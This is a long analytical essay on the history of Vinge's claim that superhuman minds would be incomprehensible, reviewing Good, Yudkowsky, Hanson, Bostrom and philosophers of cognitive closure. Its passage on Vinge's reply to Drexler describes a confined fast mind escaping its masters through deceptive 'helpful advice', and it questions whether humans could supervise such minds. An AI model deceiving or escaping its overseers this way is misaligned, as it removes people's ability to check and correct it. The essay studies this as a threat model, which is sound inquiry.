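# The argument that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to humans: its history since Vinge and how its premises fared

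## Vinge's argument and the premises it rests on, 1965 to 1993

The cognitive gap argument holds that superhuman minds would think with concepts humans cannot grasp, so humans could not understand, foresee or supervise them. If the argument is sound, people who built a machine far more intelligent than themselves could not check its work, no matter how careful they were or how willing the machine was to help. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, came to the argument through a story he could not sell, and presented its best-known form at a NASA symposium in 1993.

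In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that as a high-school senior in 1962 he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In the plot, scientists would first try the device on chimpanzees. His younger sister found everything but the chimpanzee dull, so he wrote that part and put off the story he considered important, the one with a human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, which appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!".

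Vinge did later try to write something like the important story. Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in a 1987 collection, and *Vinge law*, a page on the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, reproduces the passage. The practical moral was to keep supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise, and Vinge added that a senile superman would also do. He also drew a larger lesson from having extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Once intelligences greater than ours exist, he wrote, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. His example was television, which Mark Twain could have predicted but a dog never could.

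Vinge's lesson is a different and much bigger claim than Campbell's point. Campbell was talking about invention, since an author has to think up what the superman thinks. Understanding a thought is easier than inventing it. Readers of detective novels follow solutions they would never have found, and students follow proofs that took a great mathematician years. So the letter is decent evidence that people cannot make up a superhuman mind's thoughts in advance, but weak evidence that they could not follow those thoughts if someone laid them out.

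Vinge made the larger claim in public in the early 1980s. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* quotes his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which compared the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole. He joked there that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The entry also includes his 2001 recollection of the 1982 panel where he first used the phrase "technological singularity". He remembered arguing on the panel, without the comparison to dogs, that after human-level machines the creative impetus would no longer come from us, and the future would therefore be "in some sense unknowable".

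Vinge took the mechanism that would produce such minds from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 text by Good and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers".

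Good was more measured than Vinge about whether people would understand an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he thought that his theory of how groups of neurons carry thought would explain part of its behaviour. He was not confident about the later machines that machines would design, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He then added that man would probably build the machine "in his own image".

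### The 1993 essay, step by step

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He would be surprised, he wrote, if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Every route except the first, a standalone machine, starts from people.

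Vinge also compared humans with animals, more than once and for different purposes. He first used the comparison to make a point about speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The passage predicts rapid change "beyond any hope of control" but does not discuss whether humans could comprehend it.

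Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He found the word in Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase of a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, but thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essential part. Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

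Vinge's evidence that the future was becoming harder to foresee came from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place developments they could not imagine millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even a civilisation spread over several planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. Vinge admitted how little he could say about what would happen a month or two after the event: "I have only analogies to point to".

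The distinction that later writers took most from the essay appears almost in passing, in a reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner takes about half a minute outside. Sooner or later, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called a human-level mind that simply runs faster *weak superhumanity*. He thought built-in rules would also fail to contain such machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine much less capable, and competition would favour models without them.

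*Strong superhumanity*, by contrast, means a mind of a higher kind, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what that would be. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. The reader is meant to answer no and conclude that more time cannot overcome some differences between minds. In the NASA text, Vinge adds in parentheses that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". The version that *Whole Earth Review* printed later that year, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), lacks this remark. The omission is a pity because the remark places the barrier in the structure of the dog's brain, which one can at least imagine changing.

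Vinge spent much of the middle of the essay on that possibility for humans, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He said a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

The last part tries to describe strong superhumanity, beginning with immortality. A mind that never grows would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop, so anyone who wants to live forever has to keep growing, and the later mind may feel little kinship with the earlier one. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995) in *Wired*, Vinge illustrated this with a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, then the Atlantic. He then wrote that strongly superhuman beings would exchange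 thoughts at bandwidths far above speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could expand or shrink to fit the problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil would no longer apply, because they presuppose isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. He closed by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's use of the name God for any mind that has outgrown "the scale of our comprehension".

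Vinge explained merging, copying and resizable selves in a page of ordinary English, and readers followed him. He even guessed that some notions of ethics would survive, perhaps with rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth between them. Such a life may be impossible to imagine from the inside, but humans can think about its outline. This is in some tension with his statement to Kelly in the *Wired* interview that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". By the time of his USENIX talk (2005), he had softened the claim to "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances.

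### Five premises and a conclusion

Vinge never set out his argument in numbered steps. The reconstruction below separates it into claims that different kinds of evidence could support or undermine. The names are new, since Vinge left most of the claims unnamed.

The *ranking premise* is that minds lie on one scale, and that a mind cannot understand another far above it. All the animal comparisons depend on it, from the rabbits and robins to the statement in the *Wired* interview that the closest analogy to the Singularity is the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in an essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpts, traces the idea of a single scale to the Great Chain of Being, the ancient ordering that runs from plants through animals and humans to angels and God. Nobody expected anything to move up this order. After Darwin, most people came to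 read evolution as a line of progress, although Darwin stressed that it branches, and soon afterwards Francis Galton and Alfred Binet began to measure intelligence. Chiang thinks that only then could people imagine something more than human that was not supernatural. This history partly explains why the ranking premise feels obvious, but Vinge offered no argument for it besides the analogies.

Strong superhumanity supplies the *difference-in-kind premise*, that superhuman thought differs from ours in kind and not only in speed, memory or amount. Vinge supported this premise most directly, with the dog that gains nothing from a thousand years and with the minds that merge and copy. The dog example shows that extra time is not enough for a dog, but not whether it would be enough for a human. Someone could accept the example and still think that humans, who have language, writing and mathematics,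 have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

The *prediction premise* is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart. Campbell's letter and the opaque wall are both evidence for it. Vinge probably had better grounds for this premise than for his other claims, because he and his colleagues had tried to make such predictions and felt that they had failed.

The *foreign-concepts premise* is that superhuman ability rests on concepts humans do not have. Vinge's text gives less support for this premise. He wrote that our models must be discarded and that our frame of good and evil would not fit, but these passages concern only the failure of human concepts. He relied on the examples of the dog and the television for the further claim that the new minds would succeed by using concepts we lack.

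The *unteachability premise* is that nobody could teach those concepts to humans, whatever the time, help or explanation. Vinge only implied it, and came closest to stating it in the 1987 passage, where predicting television is "forever" beyond a dog. He never considered a superhuman mind trying to explain itself to a willing human. Several of his remarks count against the premise. The prisoner in the house gives advice that the slow masters understand well enough to act on, the rewired dog might gain some insight, and the programme of intelligence amplification rests on the assumption that people could grow towards superhuman minds.

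These premises imply the *no-supervision conclusion*, that humans cannot check or direct a superhuman mind. Vinge asserted it when he called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and denied that an ultraintelligent machine could be a tool.

The premise that people could not predict a superhuman mind does not establish on its own that they could not understand it, because people can often check what they could not predict. Nobody can guess the combination of a good safe, but anyone who hears it can try it. The premise that such a mind would use foreign concepts is not enough either, because people can learn foreign concepts. Negative numbers are foreign to everyone at first, but children learn them in a few weeks of school. The argument therefore depends heavily on the one premise that Vinge never stated, which is that humans could not learn these concepts despite every effort to teach them.

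The word "incomprehensible" tends to obscure a second argument for the same conclusion. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman. Its thoughts are ordinary human thoughts, and it escapes because it has had many more of them than its masters. This argument doesn't require a mind that differs in kind from ours or uses concepts foreign to us, so even a complete refutation of the cognitive gap argument would leave it unanswered.

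The foreign-concepts premise relies on an assumption that Vinge did not state, the *separate-origin assumption* that a machine mind would form its concepts independently of human culture. The animal analogy makes the same assumption implicitly. Humans did not learn to think from dogs, so we can infer nothing from the relation between humans and dogs about a machine that learns to think from human records. Vinge relies on the assumption when he remarks that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, and when he suggests that a creature built *de novo*, from nothing, might be kinder than one with "fang and talon" at its core. Yet three of his four routes to superhumanity begin with human minds, and Good expected a machine in man's image. If the assumption is false, a machine could still start from human ideas and move well beyond them to foreign concepts, but that would no longer be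 the natural thing to expect.

### Four senses of "incomprehensible"

Much of the later dispute is hard to follow because people who call a mind incomprehensible may mean any of four things.

They may mean that nobody can predict its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not predict its moves exactly, but they knew its goal and could expect it to win.

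Or they may mean that nobody can understand the mechanism behind a mind's behaviour. You can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but you cannot say how you do it, and a neuroscientist with a complete recording of your brain would have trouble explaining it too. Yet it is easy to predict that you will recognise your friend, so this sense is very different from the one that Deep Blue illustrates.

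A weakly superhuman mind would be incomprehensible mostly because its reasoning would be too long for a person to follow. Multiplying two 100,000-digit numbers by the method children learn at school, for example, takes ten billion single-digit multiplications. At one a second, without sleep, that would take more than three hundred years. No person could follow the whole calculation, though a ten-year-old could understand each step.

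Finally, a mind may be unable to form the concept at all. A dog can learn that the rattle of a lead means a walk, but it can never learn what a prime number is. Philosophers call this cognitive closure.

The cognitive gap argument requires cognitive closure, meaning that superhuman minds would have some thoughts no human could grasp. But Vinge's best evidence, the experience of science fiction writers, concerns unpredictability, and his most worked-out example, the prisoner, concerns speed. Someone can accept that superhuman machines would surprise us, that we would not understand their circuitry, and that their reasoning would take more than a lifetime to read, and still believe that a patient human could be taught any of their thoughts.

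### What evidence would bear on each premise

Vinge argued from analogy because he had little else to argue from in 1993. But his premises can be tested, at least in part, once machines outdo people at something worth understanding.

| Claim | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking premise | Abilities rise together from mind to mind, and understanding fails as the distance grows | A system far above people in one field is below them in another, or weaker minds follow much stronger ones |
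| Difference-in-kind premise | People with ample time, notes and helpers still cannot reach a machine's results | People reach the same results by the same means, only later |
| Prediction premise | Weaker observers consistently fail to foresee what a stronger mind does | Weaker observers make reliable forecasts of its choices |
| Foreign-concepts premise | Researchers look inside a superhuman system and find working parts that match no human idea | They find mostly familiar ideas, perhaps in new combinations |
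| Unteachability premise | Experts cannot learn a machine's concept after long and skilful instruction | Experts learn the concept and get better at the task |
| No-supervision conclusion | Weaker supervisors cannot tell good work from bad, even with tools | They can, or suitable tools let them |
| Separate-origin assumption | The most capable machines develop without human writing or examples | The most capable machines learn largely from what humans have written |

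One side of the table is sometimes harder to fill than the other. The difference is large for unteachability, because one successful lesson shows that a concept can be taught, while a failed lesson may only mean that the teacher was poor or the course too short. Foreign concepts raise a different difficulty. A researcher who finds a part of a network that matches no known idea has to decide whether the idea is new or the tools for reading networks are still crude.

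In 1993 Vinge noted that chess programs could already beat almost all human players. He suggested that tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, to see whether the pair could do better than either alone.

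## The 1998 dispute over whether superhuman minds would be unknowable

The most sustained early criticism of Vinge's claim came from the extropians, who shared his other expectations. They were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and brain. They looked forward to very long lives, machines that build things atom by atom, and "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter to an outsider, called them "transhuman technology advocates" and complained that the idea of actually doing something seemed foreign to them. Yudkowsky, then seventeen, later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

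The extropians did much of their arguing by email. Each message to their list went to every subscriber, and anyone who disagreed could quote the lines they disputed and reply underneath. Some members used pseudonyms. Damien Sullivan, who argued with Yudkowsky in 1996 and again in 1998, signed himself Twirlip of Greymist, after a character in one of Vinge's novels. People put longer arguments on web pages and announced them on the list.

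### Yudkowsky's strong version

Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he came to the subject through Vinge's line about a world that passes beyond our understanding. He read it in a library copy of *True Names*, thought "Yes, he's right", and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list that the essay tried to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. Vinge had distinguished a fast human-level mind from a mind of a higher kind, but Yudkowsky's announcement covered every being smarter than a human, however slightly.

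The essay defines a mind's smartness as the measure of what the mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Yudkowsky (1996) quoted this passage to the list two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*. The definition depends on a distinction between semantic primitives, the ideas a mind takes in whole, and semantic structures, which it has to assemble from primitives. A child learning to read has to assemble the word "horse" from its letters, which are primitives, but for an adult the whole word is a primitive. Yudkowsky compared the difference between inventing and comprehending to the difference between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. So he knew that a mind can understand much that it could never have thought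 of.

Yudkowsky proposed that a mind would get beyond human comprehension through a step he called a Perceptual Transcend, in which the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. The new minds would find obvious whatever the old ones could invent. A mind one such step beyond ours would perceive all of human knowledge in a single flash, the way people take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought that enough computing power would make this fairly easy to engineer. The new mind would then build further structures out of its enormous primitives, and human brains could reproduce even the primitives only by simulating them "through billions of years of labor".

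This supports the difference-in-kind premise better than Vinge had, because it describes a mechanism. But the mechanism's first step produces no foreign ideas, since the new primitives are pieces of human knowledge that each unpack into something people already understood. An adult who reads "horse" at a glance gets the same concept as a child who spells it out. Foreign ideas could arise in whatever the new mind builds on those primitives, but Yudkowsky admitted it was an open question whether anyone could invent a qualitatively new layer. The obstacle he did name was billions of years of work, which would make such a mind's thoughts far too long for a person to follow but doesn't show that a person could not form the concepts. His superhuman mind also starts from everything humans know, contrary to the separate-origin assumption.

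Yudkowsky also made a more personal argument in another message of December 1996. He claimed to have experienced differences in intelligence from both sides, and wrote of the "sheer blank impossibility of imagining someone smarter than you are". Like Campbell's letter, this argument concerns what people can imagine and leaves open what they could follow with help. Sullivan objected to the extrapolation behind it. He argued that comparing damaged minds with healthy ones may show that comprehension rises with ability, but nobody can assume that it keeps rising above the healthy human level, because it might level off at some universal point.

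In Yudkowsky (1996), *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, someone on the list asks whether the Singularity is supposed to be incomprehensible even to a human who grew up in it or after it. The questioner had noticed that in some of Vinge's stories set after the event, the people seem more or less ordinary but their tools make no sense. Yudkowsky attributed the ordinary people to the rules for writing about beings smarter than oneself. That may be right about the stories, but the question deserved a fuller answer, because if a person raised among superhuman minds could learn their ideas, the barrier would be upbringing and the unteachability premise would be false.

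### Goldfish and insects

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's claim closely. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one point. He invited thirty-four people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. A two-week discussion on the extropian list followed in September. Good, Dyson and Drexler, whose ideas Vinge had used or disputed in 1993, were invited but did not comment.

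Vinge found the comments odd because the critics mostly accepted that people could build a machine with a human-level mind, but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build such a machine.

Hanson's own objection is the most important one in the exchange. Vinge had said that posthumans, the beings that come after us, would be to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson questioned whether comprehension follows a single ranking, in which no creature can understand another well above it. Theories of language, logic and computation suggested to him that it does not, because they distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive particular skills but can barely abstract from their experience or communicate it. A goldfish fails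 to understand people because it cannot understand anything abstractly, and it understands a snail or another goldfish no better. Its failure is therefore no evidence about whether a creature that can think abstractly could understand one that does so much better.

Hanson held that any mind capable of abstract thought can understand the general nature of another if it knows enough about minds. As evidence, he wrote that some "really stupid" computers of his day could understand almost anything that people explained in enough detail, and that CYC, a system stocked with everyday facts, needed less detail than most. This is the weakest part of his case. CYC could store a statement and derive others from it, but that is a very shallow kind of understanding. If it counts, humans will surely understand superhuman minds, but that understanding would not be enough to check those minds' work.

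Hanson conceded that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody had developed yet. But he saw little reason to think these "could not be explained to us", or that people could not develop them on their own, and he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. He was talking about concepts for describing such minds, which may differ from the concepts those minds think with. Even so, he separated two claims that Vinge had conflated, that the relevant ideas would be new and that humans could not learn them.

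Hanson also answered the worry about complexity. He wrote that one person can handle only so much, but humanity as a whole has no such limit, and groups already understand things that none of their members does. The claim about groups is plainly true of a large company or a science, but the claim that humanity has no limit goes too far. A thousand people may each understand one part of a machine without anyone understanding why the parts together do what they do.

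Sullivan addressed the idea that superhuman minds would have better primitives. Research at the time suggested that the number line may feel obvious to people because some of their neurons are arranged as one. Sullivan wrote that dogs probably have something similar but, unlike humans, cannot get beyond the numbers built into their brains. A superhuman mind might instinctively understand transfinite numbers, the infinite quantities that mathematicians compare in size. It would find them easier than humans do, but humans can still reason about them. Sullivan also thought that humans, as general-purpose computers, could in principle follow any computation. He added that if he was wrong about what humans can comprehend, he might never know it.

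Hal Finney, a programmer, kept the comparison with animals but asked what it implies. By analogy, humans should understand posthumans no better than insects understand human society. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so a fair comparison has to use something they can do, which is model the world. Evolution has built these models into their behaviour. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and this model is partly accurate, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans with equally simple models. Finney concluded that people might predict those aspects of posthuman behaviour that fall within human models, without coming close to grasping posthumans' actual thoughts.

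Finney chose insects that predicted humans well. A beetle in a wood that a builder is about to clear may also have a good model of humans as large animals to avoid, but that model does not cover bulldozers. Finney's argument therefore refutes the claim that weaker minds can predict nothing about stronger ones, but it gives little reassurance about what they will fail to predict. It also concerns only prediction, and a cockroach that can predict when to run from humans still cannot supervise them.

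### Predicting from values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate claims: that superintelligence would arrive, that change would become extremely fast ("Verticality"), and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom thought the first two could easily be true even if the third was false. He pointed out that the third claim is a strong one, because it means nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what any present action would lead to.

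Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they have become too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom also argued that if several independent agents competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. His main argument was that we could forecast the long run by asking what the people who build the first superintelligences are likely to value. Since people would create these minds, or might become them, they should be able to influence what the minds want. Once such a mind had advanced technology, it would shape the world to suit its values.

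Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible value defines an end state, the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and the hypothesis says that history will settle onto the track towards one of these states. He allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values nobody intended, but he was confident that a superintelligence would not replace its most basic values merely because it was intelligent. He wrote that even one that wanted to fill the universe with park benches would be possible, though it was hard to see why anyone would build it.

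Bostrom's argument is much better for predicting ends than means. He said that even someone who knew that the dominant value was pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, or to imagine the resulting experiences. In that sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour. The argument is weakest where it treats mistakes as exceptions. If builders often fail to give a machine the values they intend, knowing the builders' values is of very little use to a forecaster.

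Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and noted that useful prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics also lets us rule out some futures, regardless of who does the engineering. In 1982, for example, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. But such limits leave open an immense range of possible behaviour, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

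Yudkowsky (1998) answered several of the commentators at length in *Singularity Analysis* and described two barriers to understanding. The complexity barrier consists of processes that human brains cannot understand, such as a program so dense that people could read its code without grasping the important facts about it. The simplicity barrier comes from our own assumptions, most of which rest on evolution, everyday physics, or competition between agents. A superintelligence that rebuilt things from scratch would keep none of these as we know them, so forecasts that implicitly rely on them would fail. As a test, Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity should be able to explain the argument to a machine that starts with no human assumptions.

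This is a good test, and Bostrom's appeal to economics might well fail it, because it assumes several competing agents. Yudkowsky asked whether there would be more than one agent, or any shortage of resources. The two men disagreed outright about values. Yudkowsky thought that moral questions have true answers and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discard "arbitrary" goals in favour of rationally justified ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a level of intelligence beyond which this becomes certain, at least for machines that humans could design. If Bostrom was right, someone who knew a superintelligence's original goals could predict roughly where it would take the world. On Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster would instead need to know the moral truth, and Yudkowsky said he had no idea what that was.

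Yet Yudkowsky, who had called the whole discussion futile in 1996, still found plenty to say about the question. He thought the fate of humanity depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. He reported excellent arguments on both sides of each issue, and said the arguments changed every month. Anyone can understand these questions without knowing the answers. He was also inclined to bet that the behaviour people could observe would follow a few simple rules. He still concluded that the Singularity is beyond our comprehension, but he now applied this to the "internal processes if not necessarily the external goals".

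### Wall or horizon

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, thought the word "unknowable" did harm, and both Hanson and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick quoted his complaint. Sandberg had distinguished three ideas: a "Transcension", in which people become something wholly different and unknowable; an inflexion point, where progress begins to slow; and a wall or prediction horizon, beyond which we cannot foresee much. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous because it overwhelms people and makes them feel helpless. Many discussions, he said, stopped once somebody announced that we cannot predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers may stop at the will of God. Hanson said that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who attempted an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

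A claim that would make all planning pointless should have more support than a comparison with animals, although discouraging inquiry doesn't make it false. In his answer, Vinge effectively agreed that inquiry was worthwhile. Despite his intuition, he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and he considered doing so "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually.

Alexander Chislenko, who was working on an economic model of cooperating software agents, preferred the term "Concept Horizon". A horizon depends on the observer, recedes as the observer approaches, and can be crossed at many points. Chislenko wrote that the Singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing. He expected developments to keep outpacing the understanding of unaided individuals, but thought large research groups might understand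 the whole system better than anyone had before.

This makes incomprehensibility depend on what a person knows and what tools that person has. The limit can therefore move as people learn. Some cause for concern remains, because machines might advance faster than people could learn.

Vinge's reply to Chislenko dealt with hardware trends and did not address the concept horizon. He told Broderick that a wall or prediction horizon was only part of what he had meant by "singularity". The word also conveyed that simple models stop working at some point, after which people need a more complicated description. He told another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the term's greatest weakness was probably its false suggestion that something becomes infinite. His defence of the word makes a large concession, because it presumably implies that people could find such a description.

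### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge summarised Hanson's point as the claim that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He admitted, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this". His intuition still favoured what he called the strong version of the unknowability claim, but he wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. His view had therefore begun to change no later than 1993, the year of his famous essay.

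On this more level-headed view, Vinge wrote, a superhuman mind might resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It would coordinate and correlate vast amounts of information outside its top-level consciousness. Vinge borrowed the idea from Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher whose *Society of Mind* describes a mind as many simple agents working together. The superhuman mind's inner society would be far more complicated than ours, but the top agent, which made the decisions, might not seem much deeper than a person. The whole would still be more creative and competent than any human.

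Such a creature could not say how most of its good ideas arrived, just as a person cannot say how they recognise a face, but its conscious thoughts might be quite ordinary. Yudkowsky's essay that year contains a similar figure, a Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his head. He wonders how to get a queen to some square, a question any chess player would recognise, and pauses for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue examines a million moves.

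Sullivan argued on the list that creatures of this general kind already exist. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The head of a company has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on far more information processing than any human could do. Sullivan concluded that the Singularity had already happened in terms of superhuman accomplishments. Vinge took this sort of idea seriously, writing that the notion of humanity and its machines as one great organism, which Gregory Stock called "Metaman" in a book, now seemed much more plausible to him as a gentle route to superhumanity. He recalled that a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had said he thought this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago.

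Vinge still entertained the stranger possibilities. With his replies he included a short essay, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, which he jokingly introduced, with a smiley, as one possible "flavor of unknowability". In the essay, future minds behave partly like bacteria and partly like business corporations. Bacteria pass genes across what we would call species, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. Corporations merge and divide, and their knowledge often survives their failure. A world of such minds would have no persistent selves, and a very large mind could break up into human-sized ones when that was more efficient.

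On 16 September he summarized his position for the list in two points. He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the form of the world afterwards completely open, and that he liked speculating about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

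Hanson replied within the hour, "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to support a focused discussion. Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. This is slightly unfair, since Vinge still claimed that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree, and someone who finds a subject harder to understand can study longer or find a better teacher.

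### Which premises had weakened

The 1998 dispute damaged the ranking premise most. If abstract thought is a threshold, the distance between goldfish and humans doesn't tell us the distance between humans and anything else, and Vinge had only an intuition to offer in reply. There might be a second threshold above ours that we can't perceive, just as a goldfish can't perceive language. The difference-in-kind premise could survive in that form, but it would need a reason to expect such a threshold, and Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcend is mostly a reason to expect very long thoughts. Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, also argued from Vinge's example of a dog that if running a dog's mind faster never produces a human one, running a human-level machine faster may never produce a mind of a higher kind.

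The premise that superhuman minds cannot be predicted was no longer absolute, since even Yudkowsky made forecasts. The participants still disagreed about how far such forecasts could go and whether a mind keeps its goals as it becomes smarter. Yudkowsky later restated the argument about prediction more carefully.

The foreign-concepts premise was almost untested, since there was no superhuman thinker whose concepts anyone could examine. Hanson and Sullivan had good but only general reasons to doubt the unteachability premise. Both sides had moved away from the separate-origin assumption. Yudkowsky's superhuman mind began with the whole of human knowledge, and Bostrom's would be made by us or might even be us.

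Hardly anyone discussed whether people could check a superhuman mind's work. Bostrom hoped that its builders would give it the right values at the start, and a machine that kept those values would need much less supervision.

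## Whether human reasoning has an upper limit

The 1998 dispute produced only general reasons for or against the premise that nobody could teach humans a superhuman mind's concepts. Philosophers had been debating a similar question since the 1980s, mostly without machines in mind. They asked whether the human brain can form every concept it would need to understand the world.

### Limits built into the mind

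The British philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure in a 1989 paper on why nobody can explain how a brain produces consciousness. He defined a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. McGinn thought that some ordinary natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness and that humans will never conceive of it. He argued that people can observe their experiences only through introspection and brain tissue only by examining brains, and that neither method can yield a concept that connects the two.

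The American philosopher Jerry Fodor had already argued for a more general limit in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He held that a mind needs some structure of its own to learn anything, and that any such structure will make some ideas easy to grasp and others impossible. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long reasoned this way about language. He argues that children learn to speak from patchy evidence because they are born prepared for languages of a certain form, which leaves them unprepared for others.

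The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions experiments by Moro, an Italian linguist, on "impossible" languages, which have rules of a kind no human grammar uses, such as always putting "not" after the third word. Volunteers could still learn these rules, although the brain area most involved in grammar did not respond as it does to a real language. So people can learn ideas their brains are not naturally equipped for, though in a clumsier way.

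Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, takes his main example from physics. Early modern scientists pictured the world as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. Physicists eventually stopped asking for a mechanical explanation and settled for a theory they could use. Chomsky concludes that some parts of reality are beyond scientific understanding. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020), he accepts that people call this view mysterianism but thinks "truism" is a better name.

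Yet students now learn Newton's theory at school, and engineers check one another's calculations with it. They can tell a right answer from a wrong one despite whatever they fail to understand about gravity. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects to McGinn on similar grounds, arguing that we might be able to state and test a theory even if it may never feel intelligible to us. McGinn needs the stronger claim that we could never have the theory at all. The cognitive gap argument needs it too, because a supervisor does not need a feeling of insight.

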